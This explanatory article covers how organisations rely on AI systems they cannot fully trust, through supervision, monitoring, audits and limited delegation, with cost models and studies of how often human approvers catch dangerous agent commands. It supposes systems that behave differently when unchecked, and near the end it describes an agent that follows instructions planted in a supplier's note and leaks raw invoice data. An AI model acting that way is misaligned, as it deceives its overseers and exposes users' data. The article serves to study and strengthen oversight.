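# How to use AI systems that are not known to be trustworthy: supervision, monitoring, audits and limited delegation

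## What does it mean to rely on an AI system without trusting it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read medical scans, screen job applications, write software and carry out errands on the internet. Their users seldom have proof that a system will do what they want in every case. They use it anyway because it saves time or money or does something they cannot do themselves, and they take precautions. Someone reads the output before it is released. Software records what the system does. The system has access to only some files, and an outside examiner reviews the results once a year.

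Reliance, trust and trustworthiness are different things, though everyday speech confuses them. A person *relies* on an AI system by acting on its output or letting it act, whatever that person believes about it. *Trust* is an attitude, while *trustworthiness* is a property of the thing or person trusted, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes at the outset. Researchers who study how people use AI advice also measure trust and reliance separately. In these measurements, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes them, trust is a user's general impression of a system, and reliance is whether the user accepts or rejects its advice case by case. The two need not match. Earlier work reviewed in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that people may accept advice from a system they have reservations about.

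### Trusting and merely relying

The philosopher Annette Baier drew the best-known distinction between trust and reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she wrote. In her account, trusting someone means counting on their good will towards you, whereas merely relying on them means counting on habit, fear or some other motive compatible with ill will. Her example is a local shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, but they now count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits.

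Failed reliance also feels different from failed trust. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not let down. Baier held that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later philosophers kept betrayal and dropped being let down. But even being let down presupposes someone whose good will one was counting on, and it is hard to see who that would be when one relies on software.

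Several philosophers conclude that it is a category mistake to speak of trusting AI. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2018 that trust holds between peers, one of whom believes the other's promises. Because AI is a set of software techniques, and these are not people's peers, she concluded that no one can trust it. The relational view set out in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) adds a moral objection, that the project of designing trustworthy AI moves trust from people to artefacts and can hide the responsibility of those who built and deployed them.

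Lewis, Marsh and Pitt quote Bryson's argument but reject her definition of trust. They point out that a person trusts a service dog not to lead the way into traffic, even though the dog is not a peer and has promised nothing. They prefer the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition, in which trust is the probability that one agent assigns to another's doing something, before the first can monitor whether it happens. This definition doesn't exclude machines. They agree with Bryson about accountability, though. When an algorithm set British school-leavers' grades in 2020, the public complained that the algorithm had got it wrong. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt think it had almost certainly done what the people behind it specified, and that those people escaped the blame.

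Both definitions have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Gambetta's with "risk-assessment views", which critics fault for leaving no difference between trust and mere reliance. Critics of Baier's definition object that people trust strangers without assuming their good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim.

*Caveat Usor* accepts that some kinds of trust require motives that current AI systems lack, but argues that people can trust software in another sense, by no longer questioning whether it is doing its job. The paper recommends combining this trust with vigilance, meaning a readiness to start questioning again when signs of malfunction appear. It distinguishes this readiness from actively searching for such signs, which it considers incompatible with trust.

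That separation matters more in practice than the rest of the dispute. Someone who reads every output, logs every action or commissions a yearly audit is searching for failures, and so does not trust the system in this sense, however good it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that, past some threshold, the more we monitor and constrain people, the less we trust them. The two camps disagree about what to call the attitude of a user who has stopped checking, but both could accept that such a user needs good evidence. *Justified trust*, in a sense that requires no good will from a machine, is reliance without checking, backed by adequate evidence that the system will do what its user wants. A user without that evidence needs another source of safety, as Baier's shoppers had in the guards.

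### Three reasons to withhold trust

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trusting someone involves relying on them to be both competent and willing to do what they are trusted to do. Evidence of an AI system's competence or willingness may be inadequate, or evidence that was once adequate may be out of date, and each of these problems needs a different safeguard.

**The error rate is unknown.** Suppose a company starts using an AI system to extract the amounts from its suppliers' invoices. The company doesn't suspect the system of anything, but it hasn't measured how often the system makes mistakes on these invoices. As a safeguard, a clerk compares the output with the original invoices, checking every one at first and later a random sample, and corrects any mistakes. A random sample works because mistakes among the unchecked invoices should resemble those among the checked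 ones. With enough comparisons, the company can estimate the error rate and decide whether it is acceptable.

**The system's aims cannot be verified.** "Aims" here means whatever training has disposed the system to bring about, and implies nothing about an inner life. A system might process every sampled invoice correctly but behave differently when its inputs indicate that no one is checking, or when more money is at stake. A clean record is then weak evidence, because the checked cases no longer represent the unchecked ones. Limits on what the system can access still work. If it can propose payments but has no access to the bank account, it cannot send money by itself, whatever its aims. Independent checks on the proposals also help, provided the system cannot influence them.

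**Conditions have changed since the test.** Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, observe that even a minor change in the environment can put a system outside the conditions that suit it. The human operator then has to notice the change or be warned in time. The change may be only in how the system is used. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, imagine a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that a passenger can take over when rain blinds the sensors. The plan fails once the car starts carrying children, who cannot take over, even though its software is unchanged. A written list of the conditions the test covered helps, as do records that show when inputs or results drift, and a new test when they do. The list is not enough by itself because, as Tsamados and colleagues argue against a similar proposal, nobody can specify all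 the relevant conditions of a complex environment in advance.

One system can have all three gaps at once, and a remedy for one does little for the others. Checking more routine invoices doesn't verify the system's aims, and cutting off its access to the bank account doesn't stop it from misreading amounts. Neither measure, by itself, will reveal that a large supplier has changed its invoice format.

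### Four practices

The safeguards come down to four practices, which differ in who acts, when, and with what power.

| Practice | Who acts | When | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited delegation | Whoever hands over the task | Before the system acts | Fixes what the system may access, spend or change |
| Supervision | A person who follows the system's work | During the work | Corrects or stops the system |
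| Monitoring | Software that keeps records and runs automated checks | During the work, with records for later use | Lets an action run, blocks it or refers it to a person |
| Audit | An examiner independent of the system and its operator | Periodically, before or after a stretch of use | Reports findings, on which others must act |

Limited delegation follows the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives a program only the access its task requires. The active part of monitoring is the automated check, a model or rule that reviews an action. Monitoring is connected to supervision by *referral*, which means sending a selected case to a person.

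A supervisor can be either *in the loop*, approving each step before it takes effect, or *on the loop*, watching while the system acts and able to intervene. Many AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools, put their users in the loop with *permission prompts*, which ask for consent before an action runs. The two positions match levels 5 and 6 of a ten-level scale of automation by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank, which Tsamados and colleagues reproduce. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it. If the supervisor isn't paying attention, the work stops at level 5 but continues unchecked at level 6.

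"In plenty of time" is a hard condition to meet. Manheim and Homewood point out that low-level control of a car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to step in. A person may also watch every change a language model makes to a complex program's code and still not understand the consequences, since even the program's own developers often do not. Approval in the loop can be just as ineffective, because some designs include a human only to tick a box and leave no room for judgement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite conflicting evidence, makes both watching and approving less reliable.

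Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" more broadly, to cover two things that are often confused in laws and standards. *Control* is operational and aims to prevent failure, acting before or while the system runs. *Oversight* reviews what has happened, or works at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them or give firms a reason to avoid future ones. Sandboxes (closed environments in which software can do no outside damage), programmed limits and a human in the loop are controls. Incident reports, liability and third-party reviews are oversight. Limited delegation falls under control and audits under oversight. Monitoring is control when it can block an action, such as a payment, and oversight when it only produces a log for someone to read later.

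Oversight can also serve prevention, but only when it is combined with a control. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, prevents nothing until someone fixes what they find. Whether an activity counts as oversight or control also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A human inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of an automated production line is overseeing the line if it is treated as a separate machine, but is part of the control if the inspector and the line are treated as one system. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, but they insist that the documentation state which risk each method addresses, under what conditions it works and how it can fail, so it is not enough to write that "there is a human in the loop".

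For want of better measures, they suggest multiplying three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose a reviewer sees half of a system's errors, recognises 80 per cent of those and corrects 90 per cent of the ones recognised. The reviewer then corrects 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36 per cent, of all errors. The detection rate, here 80 per cent, is the reviewer's *catch rate*, the share of errors the reviewer recognises among those seen. Even with a high catch rate, most errors will go uncorrected if most never reach the reviewer.

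### The Dagstuhl framework

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, defines human oversight as work that people deliberately take on to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. This vocabulary differs from that of the four practices because here people do the monitoring, and software is an optional aid.

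Under this definition, an overseer needs to receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer also needs the authority to act and an action that is feasible in the circumstances. Gaube and colleagues warn that without these conditions, an organisation makes its staff responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

The paper divides oversight into at least three layers. *Real-time oversight* halts, changes or overrides single outputs before harm occurs. *Systemic oversight* looks at many cases together and leads to retraining, redesign or a different way of working. *Compliance oversight* enforces regulations and contracts. The paper's general description has compliance officers watching in real time, but in its worked example they rely on scheduled audits and incident notices, which seems more realistic. The layers are roles, so one person may work in several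 and pass information between them.

So far the framework has been tested only for usability. Its developers filled in their template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and in the hiring case found that two designated overseers might each leave the oversight to the other. They did not measure whether the framework reduced harm. They also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI systems interact, and that such systems may need containment, a form of limited delegation, built in before deployment.

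In the medical case, a hospital uses an AI system to search head CT scans for bleeding and other urgent findings. The system marks suspect regions, attaches a probability and moves worrying scans up the queue. The reporting radiologist checks its marks in real time against the image, the patient's history and earlier scans, and overrides the system where they conflict. Senior radiologists and safety staff form the systemic layer. Every week or month they review alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, and they can restrict the system to certain patients or suspend it. Regulators and compliance officers compare the system's record with its approved use, and can order retraining or withdraw the approval.

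Gaube and colleagues list different scanners, scanning protocols and patient groups among the conditions under which such a system may perform worse. Suppose the hospital installs a new scanner and the system begins to miss small bleeds on its images. Each radiologist might correct only one or two more reports than usual and not notice a problem. The senior radiologists would see the rise in the monthly count of overrides, and they have the authority to stop using the system on scans from that machine until someone has tested it again.

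## When is an untrusted system worth using once the checking is paid for?

Precautions like the hospital's reduce the savings from using an AI system. Whether any savings remain depends on a few quantities that an organisation can estimate for each kind of task.

### A rule for one task

Take again the company whose AI system reads its suppliers' invoices, and count in dollars per invoice. Let *b* be the gain from using the system instead of doing the task the existing way, leaving the system's errors aside. Let *p* be the system's error rate and *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches. On average, unchecked use is then worth

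*b* − *pL*.

A check costs *c* whether or not it finds anything. It catches a share *q* of the errors (the catch rate), and each caught error costs *r* to repair, while the others still cost *L*. Checked use is therefore worth

*b* − *c* − *p*[*qr* + (1 − *q*)*L*].

Checking is worthwhile when *c* is less than *pq*(*L* − *r*), that is, when a check costs less than the chance of catching an error multiplied by the amount that catching it saves.

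Suppose an AI system saves a company $10 per invoice but gets 2 per cent of invoices wrong. An uncaught error costs $1,000, checking an invoice costs $3 and repairing a caught error costs $50. Without checks, errors cost 2 per cent of $1,000, or $20 per invoice, so the company loses $10 per invoice. If a clerk checks every invoice and catches 70 per cent of the errors, the average error costs 0.7 × $50 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $335. At a 2 per cent error rate, that is $6.70 per invoice. After paying $3 for the check, the company gains 30 cents per invoice.

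If the clerk catches only 13.6 per cent of errors, a rate researchers have measured in human supervisors, the company loses about $10.40 per invoice. That is more than it would lose with no check, because the check costs $3 and saves about $2.60.

| Loss from an uncaught error | Check | Value per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | None | −$10.00 |
| $1,000 | Catches 70% of errors | +$0.30 |
| $1,000 | Catches 13.6% of errors | −$10.42 |
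| $200 | None | +$6.00 |
| $200 | Catches 70% of errors | +$5.10 |

In the $200 rows, the company limits the system's authority, for instance by capping the payments it can make. Unchecked use now gains $6, and the 70 per cent check isn't worth having, since it costs $3 and saves only $2.10.

If a missed error costs $1,000, checking is better than not checking once the clerk catches about 16 per cent of the errors, but the system is only worth using if the clerk catches more than about 68 per cent. A clerk who catches half of them cuts the company's loss from $10 to $3.50, which still leaves the company worse off than if it went back to the old way of working.

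The error rate has similar cut-offs. If the clerk catches 70 per cent of errors, the company should use the system unchecked when *p* is below about 0.45 per cent, check it when *p* is between 0.45 and about 2.1 per cent, and not use it above that. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds such abrupt switches in a more general model, in which a worker chooses how often to hand tasks to an AI system and how hard to check the results. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks handed over, so the best share is almost always all or none, and a tiny difference in checking skill can switch the worker from one to the other.

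### What a catch rate leaves out

The rule's *q* has to count only the errors that a reviewer both recognises and corrects. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI flags for payment errors in SNAP, the United States food-assistance programme. In its standard case, the AI flags 80 per cent of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors among the flags, so *q* is 64 per cent. Failed corrections still take up reviewers' time. On the invoice figures, lowering *q* from 80 to 64 per cent would turn a gain of $2.20 per invoice into a loss of 84 cents.

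Reviewers also introduce errors. In *Who Should Verify?* (2026), a language model called Haiku-4-5 reviewed another model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions. It corrected 98 of the 214 wrong answers, a catch rate of 46 per cent, but changed 122 right answers into wrong ones, so the number of right answers fell from 786 to 762. Likewise, the invoice company loses its profit of 30 cents if the clerk spoils more than about three correct invoices in every 10,000.

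One way to allow for this is to estimate how many errors remain after review, whoever made them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives such a rule for data that software reads from financial documents. Review is worth its cost when it reduces the chance of an error by more than the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. On the invoice figures, 0.6 per cent of invoices are still wrong after review and the cost is 0.3 per cent of the loss, so review is worthwhile above an error rate of 0.9 per cent. This threshold is twice the earlier 0.45 per cent because the rule assumes the error rate after review stays the same even as the system improves, which is realistic if the reviewer made most of the remaining errors.

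A check also catches more errors the longer it takes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of still having missed an error shrinks exponentially with time. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and loses 600 minutes if it escapes. Checking is then not worth the time when fewer than 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error. Above that point the best checking time grows slowly, from about four minutes at an error rate of 2 per cent to about twelve at 10 per cent. In both cases 0.85 per cent of drafts still go out with an error. A better system therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85 per cent and checking can stop. This result is exact only for this search curve, and Lijo shows that with other curves the share of escaped errors drifts.

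### Comparison with the people it replaces

The existing process makes errors too, and their cost belongs in *b*. Suppose the $10 gain counted only saved labour, and the clerk who used to enter the invoices got 1 per cent of them wrong, at $1,000 each. Those errors cost another $10 per invoice, so *b* is $20. Using the AI system then breaks even without checking and gains $10.30 with it. A company that asks only whether the system makes mistakes would reject it, even though fewer errors remain after checking than the clerk made.

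Lijo proposes making this comparison by direct measurement. An independent examiner looks at finished work from people with and without the tool, and records the time saved and the extra errors that got through. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task gives the *break-even defect cost*. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. If the tool is no slower and lets through no more errors, it is worth using however long an error takes to deal with.

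Time saved, on its own, can be a very misleading measure of whether a system is worth using. Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants received a task chosen to be just beyond an AI model's ability. Those with access to the model finished faster than those without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

A person and a system with the same error rate may also cause different losses. A tired clerk makes scattered mistakes, while a system that misreads one supplier's new invoice format will misread it every time. Fifty identical errors may be easier to spot than fifty scattered ones, or they may all reach the same supplier before anyone notices. The comparison therefore needs a separate *L* for the person and the system.

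### Where the rule breaks down

The rule requires a value for *p*, which is often unknown for an untrusted system. Small errors in the estimate matter, because the checked invoice system earns 30 cents at an error rate of 2 per cent and loses money at 2.1 per cent. Showing that the system needs no check is harder still. Lijo uses a standard statistical result, that a run of cases without an error shows with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about three divided by the number of cases. To show that the rate is below 0.45 per cent, the company needs about 660 carefully audited invoices in a row without a mistake. A system with a true error rate of 0.4 per cent would be good enough to run unchecked, but it would pass that test only about 7 per cent of the time. If the system behaves differently when nobody is checking, no number of clean audits can show that it needs no check.

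Underestimating the error rate is worse than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of checking and repair per task but loses about 33 minutes overall once the errors that got through are counted. A worker who overestimates it tenfold loses only about seven minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people, using short briefs with nine figures each. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none.

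The rule uses average gains and losses, so it can mislead a firm that could not survive a very large loss. Suppose a system gains $10 per task and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $5 million loss. The average loss is $5 per task, so under the rule, the firm would use the system unchecked. Over 100,000 tasks, the firm would earn $1 million but run a 9.5 per cent risk of at least one such loss, which would bankrupt it if it had $2 million in reserve. The firm also could not easily confirm the one-in-a-million figure, since that would take about three million tasks without such a loss. Irreversible harm is a further problem, because the rule applies only if a caught error can be repaired at a cost of *r*. If the check comes after a payment has gone out or a patient has had the wrong treatment, catching the error may prevent very little of the harm.

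**Losses that fall on someone else.** Suppose an uncaught invoice error still costs $1,000 in total, but the supplier bears $800 of it. The company counts only its own $200 as *L*, so it runs the system unchecked and gains $6 per invoice, while the company and the supplier together lose $10 per invoice. A spending limit would give the company the same figures, but it would prevent the $800 loss instead of shifting it to the supplier.

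The same split can occur within an organisation. Huang and colleagues give illustrative values in which the AI system succeeds at 65 per cent of tasks and the worker at 75 per cent. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12. Doing a task by hand also takes effort, which counts as 2 points against the worker and 30 per cent of that against the institution. A worker who cannot spot the system's errors averages 2.5 points per task by hand and 3.1 by handing it over, so they hand it over, and the institution's average falls from 6.9 points to 4.9. This happens even though the worker has made no mistake and has no bias towards the machine. A worker who is good at spotting errors could make the institution better off with the same tool, so the model predicts that AI will widen the differences between workers.

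### What checking costs in practice

Companies seldom publish what they spend on checking. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight often makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable cost of running an AI customer-service agent at a bank. Tokens, the units of text by which AI providers charge, make up only 20 to 25 per cent. Halving the cost of oversight would therefore save more than making tokens free. These percentages exclude fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent.

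McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review only 10 to 20 per cent of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. If that share also held for customer service, reviewing one run would cost roughly 14 to 38 times as much as the tokens for a run. The system can still save money. In McKinsey's example of opening a bank account, the total cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to $10–30, with two to four teams of people providing oversight. McKinsey advises companies on such projects and doesn't explain how it arrived at any of these figures, so they are best read as a consultancy's estimates.

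Reviewing the output also limits how much time a system can save. *GDPval* (2025) is OpenAI's test of AI models on real professional tasks, and OpenAI announced that frontier models could do these tasks about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo contrasts this with the paper's own figure for GPT-5, a speed-up of 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. Newer models fail less often, which leaves less work to redo, but Lijo calculates that review time alone would cap GPT-5's speed-up at 3.6 times even if it never failed.

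The most detailed record of what happens to checking when output grows is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of *pull requests* merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the code. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

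Not all of that increase is due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, adjusting for changes that affected the whole company in a given month, and found that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. They consider this closer to an upper bound than an industry average, because the company was keen on AI and didn't limit its developers' use of the tools.

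The total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 and the number of people reviewing them by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. In terms of the rule, the company held down *c* by replacing part of its human checking with AI review, whose *q* it did not know.

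Early on, developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by more bug fixes than new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that such measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain.

The evidence is less clear on whether AI-written code takes more work to review. He and colleagues found that it took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to the merge, but went through no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8 per cent more review rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

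### Does automation get cheap faster than checking?

The software company may be an early example of a general pattern. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, broadly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating tasks is falling much faster than the cost of verifying the results.

In one economic model, the cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. As computing power grows, this cost falls towards zero. The cost of verifying is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn the true outcome, divided by the expert's experience. That time is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment in a new company, and cheaper computing does not by itself shorten it.

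Some tasks cost less to automate than to pay a person to do, but verifying the results would cost more than the firm's budget allows. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will automate many of these tasks anyway, because a firm compares the cost of verification only with its own share of any damage, like the company that leaves $800 of the damage to its supplier. They expect the problem to grow, since automation also removes the routine work that teaches junior staff how to verify results.

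This conclusion follows partly from a definition. Catalini and colleagues reclassify a form of verification as execution once it becomes measurable, as when a program either passes or fails a test. Checking that machines make cheap therefore no longer counts as verification, and what remains is expensive more or less by definition. Their formula also counts the whole wait until the truth emerges as a cost, though a clerk can compare an entry with the original invoice without waiting for the supplier to complain. Catalini and colleagues accept that better records and monitoring can shorten the wait, but their proof that automation outgrows verification assumes that institutions don't change.

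The cost of automation doesn't always fall in practice either. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. McKinsey reports that companies are spending more on AI even though the price of a token keeps falling. Still, $856 a month is far less than a developer's pay, so producing more code remained cheap compared with hiring people to read it.

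Evidence that unverified use is spreading comes mostly from software, where the records are public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the median gap between the review rates for these and for AI-assisted ones was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among developers the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30 per cent, but it was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI help were closed without any explicit review. These findings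 fit the prediction, though none shows that reviews were skipped because of the effort of verification.

AI may also reduce the work of checking, sometimes just by citing its sources and giving its confidence in each answer. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four language models on six kinds of financial document work and calculated how much of the output a person must review to keep errors below 1 per cent. When a system gave no confidence level, the reviewer had to read everything. When it gave both sources and confidence, the reviewer could start with the least certain answers and stop after 49 per cent of the output, which kept errors within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the system check its own work as well reduced the share to 44 per cent, but the work took 2.3 times as long as with the plain system, and errors stayed within the limit in 16 set-ups. Most of the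 test documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so a firm would probably have to review more.

AI can also filter work before an expert sees it. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie and Ye (2026) use one component to propose errors in an AI-generated solution and another to test whether each is real and serious, because confirming a specific error can be easier than discovering one. They aim to discard as many invalid solutions as possible while rarely discarding a valid one, so that experts have fewer to read.

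Catalini and colleagues recognise that AI checking will become very cheap, but regard it as a trap because a checker with the same blind spots as the system will approve the errors that matter most. Their model represents this as a penalty much greater than 1 on how fast a system drifts from what people want, but they assume the penalty and do not measure it.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested how well the same model and models from other companies could find errors planted in AI-written material. Even pooled, their reviews caught only 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, and they also reported some errors that were not there. A check with a similar catch rate would lose the invoice company more than $2 per invoice if it cost $3, but an AI check might cost 10 cents. If false alarms cost nothing, the company would then gain 67 cents per invoice, more than it gets from the human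 clerk who catches 70 per cent.

Using both checks could be better still, depending on how many errors both would miss. If the clerk catches 70 per cent of the errors the AI check misses, the same rate as for errors overall, the company gains about $3.40 per invoice. If the clerk's 70 per cent already includes every error the AI check catches, the AI check adds nothing and the gain is 20 cents.

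## How many of an AI system's errors do human supervisors catch?

The 13.6 per cent catch rate in the invoice example comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, by default it asked the user to approve each of these actions. Before replacing those prompts with an automated check, Anthropic compared the check with people.

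### One dangerous command in a long session

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

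Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked the dangerous command they were shown. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 per cent of the time, against about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the decline compares different people and doesn't track anyone as they tire. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked faster.

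Adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6 per cent instead of 89.0.

The 13.6 per cent cannot be assumed to hold for ordinary work. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the figure to justify its new default. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. The danger was also planted and obvious, while real errors are often harder to see. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the check, which matters because a check that blocked everything would also have caught all 1,053 commands.

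Data from real sessions support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live company database. Among those that used an automated check instead, the figure was 2.4 per cent. However, users had chosen which approval method to use, and an AI model graded the harm.

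### Higher catch rates in smaller experiments

People supervising agents have done much better elsewhere. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers each approved or refused 12 proposed actions in tasks involving email, shared documents and purchasing. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set at the start. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt, with a short description of the action, refused 45 per cent of the violations.

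Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading the user's bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions.

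| Experiment | Supervisors | Bad actions they faced | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | Six in 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | Seven in 18 | 59.6% |

The gap is most likely due to how common the bad actions were. Someone who finds a problem in every second or third request has reason to keep reading, and these participants had no other work to do. None of the three experiments varied the share of bad actions while holding everything else fixed, so this is a guess. But everyday use is more like the long coding session, because dangerous requests are rare and each prompt interrupts other work. An organisation with no measurements of its own would be safer planning for a catch rate near 14 per cent than near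 60.

The measured catch rate also depends on what counts as an error. Yan's participants blocked 79 per cent of attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12 per cent of attempts to phone the airport and confirm the flight. Both counted as overreach because neither was part of the task. Some participants may have been happy with the phone call, in which case 59.6 per cent understates the share of *unwanted* actions they stopped.

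Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47.7 per cent of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers may overstate how careful practitioners are. In the same survey, 73 per cent said they fully understand what their agents do, but almost half of the 18 practitioners interviewed described partial understanding or none.

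Some users never see the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. If people caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands in the remaining sessions, and dangerous commands were equally common in both kinds of session, manual approval would catch only about 10 per cent overall. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and lists 80 in which automatic approval played a part. Users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

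### Approving actions and approving plans

Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 99 per cent of commands if 99 per cent were harmless. A more informative comparison is with the plans that the agent presents for approval, which users reject 39 per cent of the time.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. They probably do, but users often reject a plan for reasons other than an error, because a harmless plan may still not be what they want. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described planning as a negotiation. They asked the agent to justify its choices, split the task into smaller pieces and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves, partly because a design is easier to change than finished code. Once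 the agent was running, they rarely watched it. The 39 per cent figure is therefore not the share of errors that users catch. Nobody has counted how many of the rejected plans were faulty, or how many faulty plans users approved.

Even so, the contrast suggests asking people about choices they can judge. A developer can usually tell whether a program should have a new database, but may have no idea what a long shell command will do to their files. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents let users reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach, and vice versa. A bare "no" to a deletion leaves it unclear whether the agent should delete something else or stop deleting.

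Supervisors who check an agent's plan can still miss errors, because the agent may not follow it. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* tended to treat the plan as a faithful account of the work. Hossain and colleagues give an example in which doing so would miss a violation. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the auditor. Midway, the agent reads a supplier's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a report. It then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The plan was fine, and the final request involves a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file. A supervisor would notice the violation only by connecting the file with the raw rows it came from.

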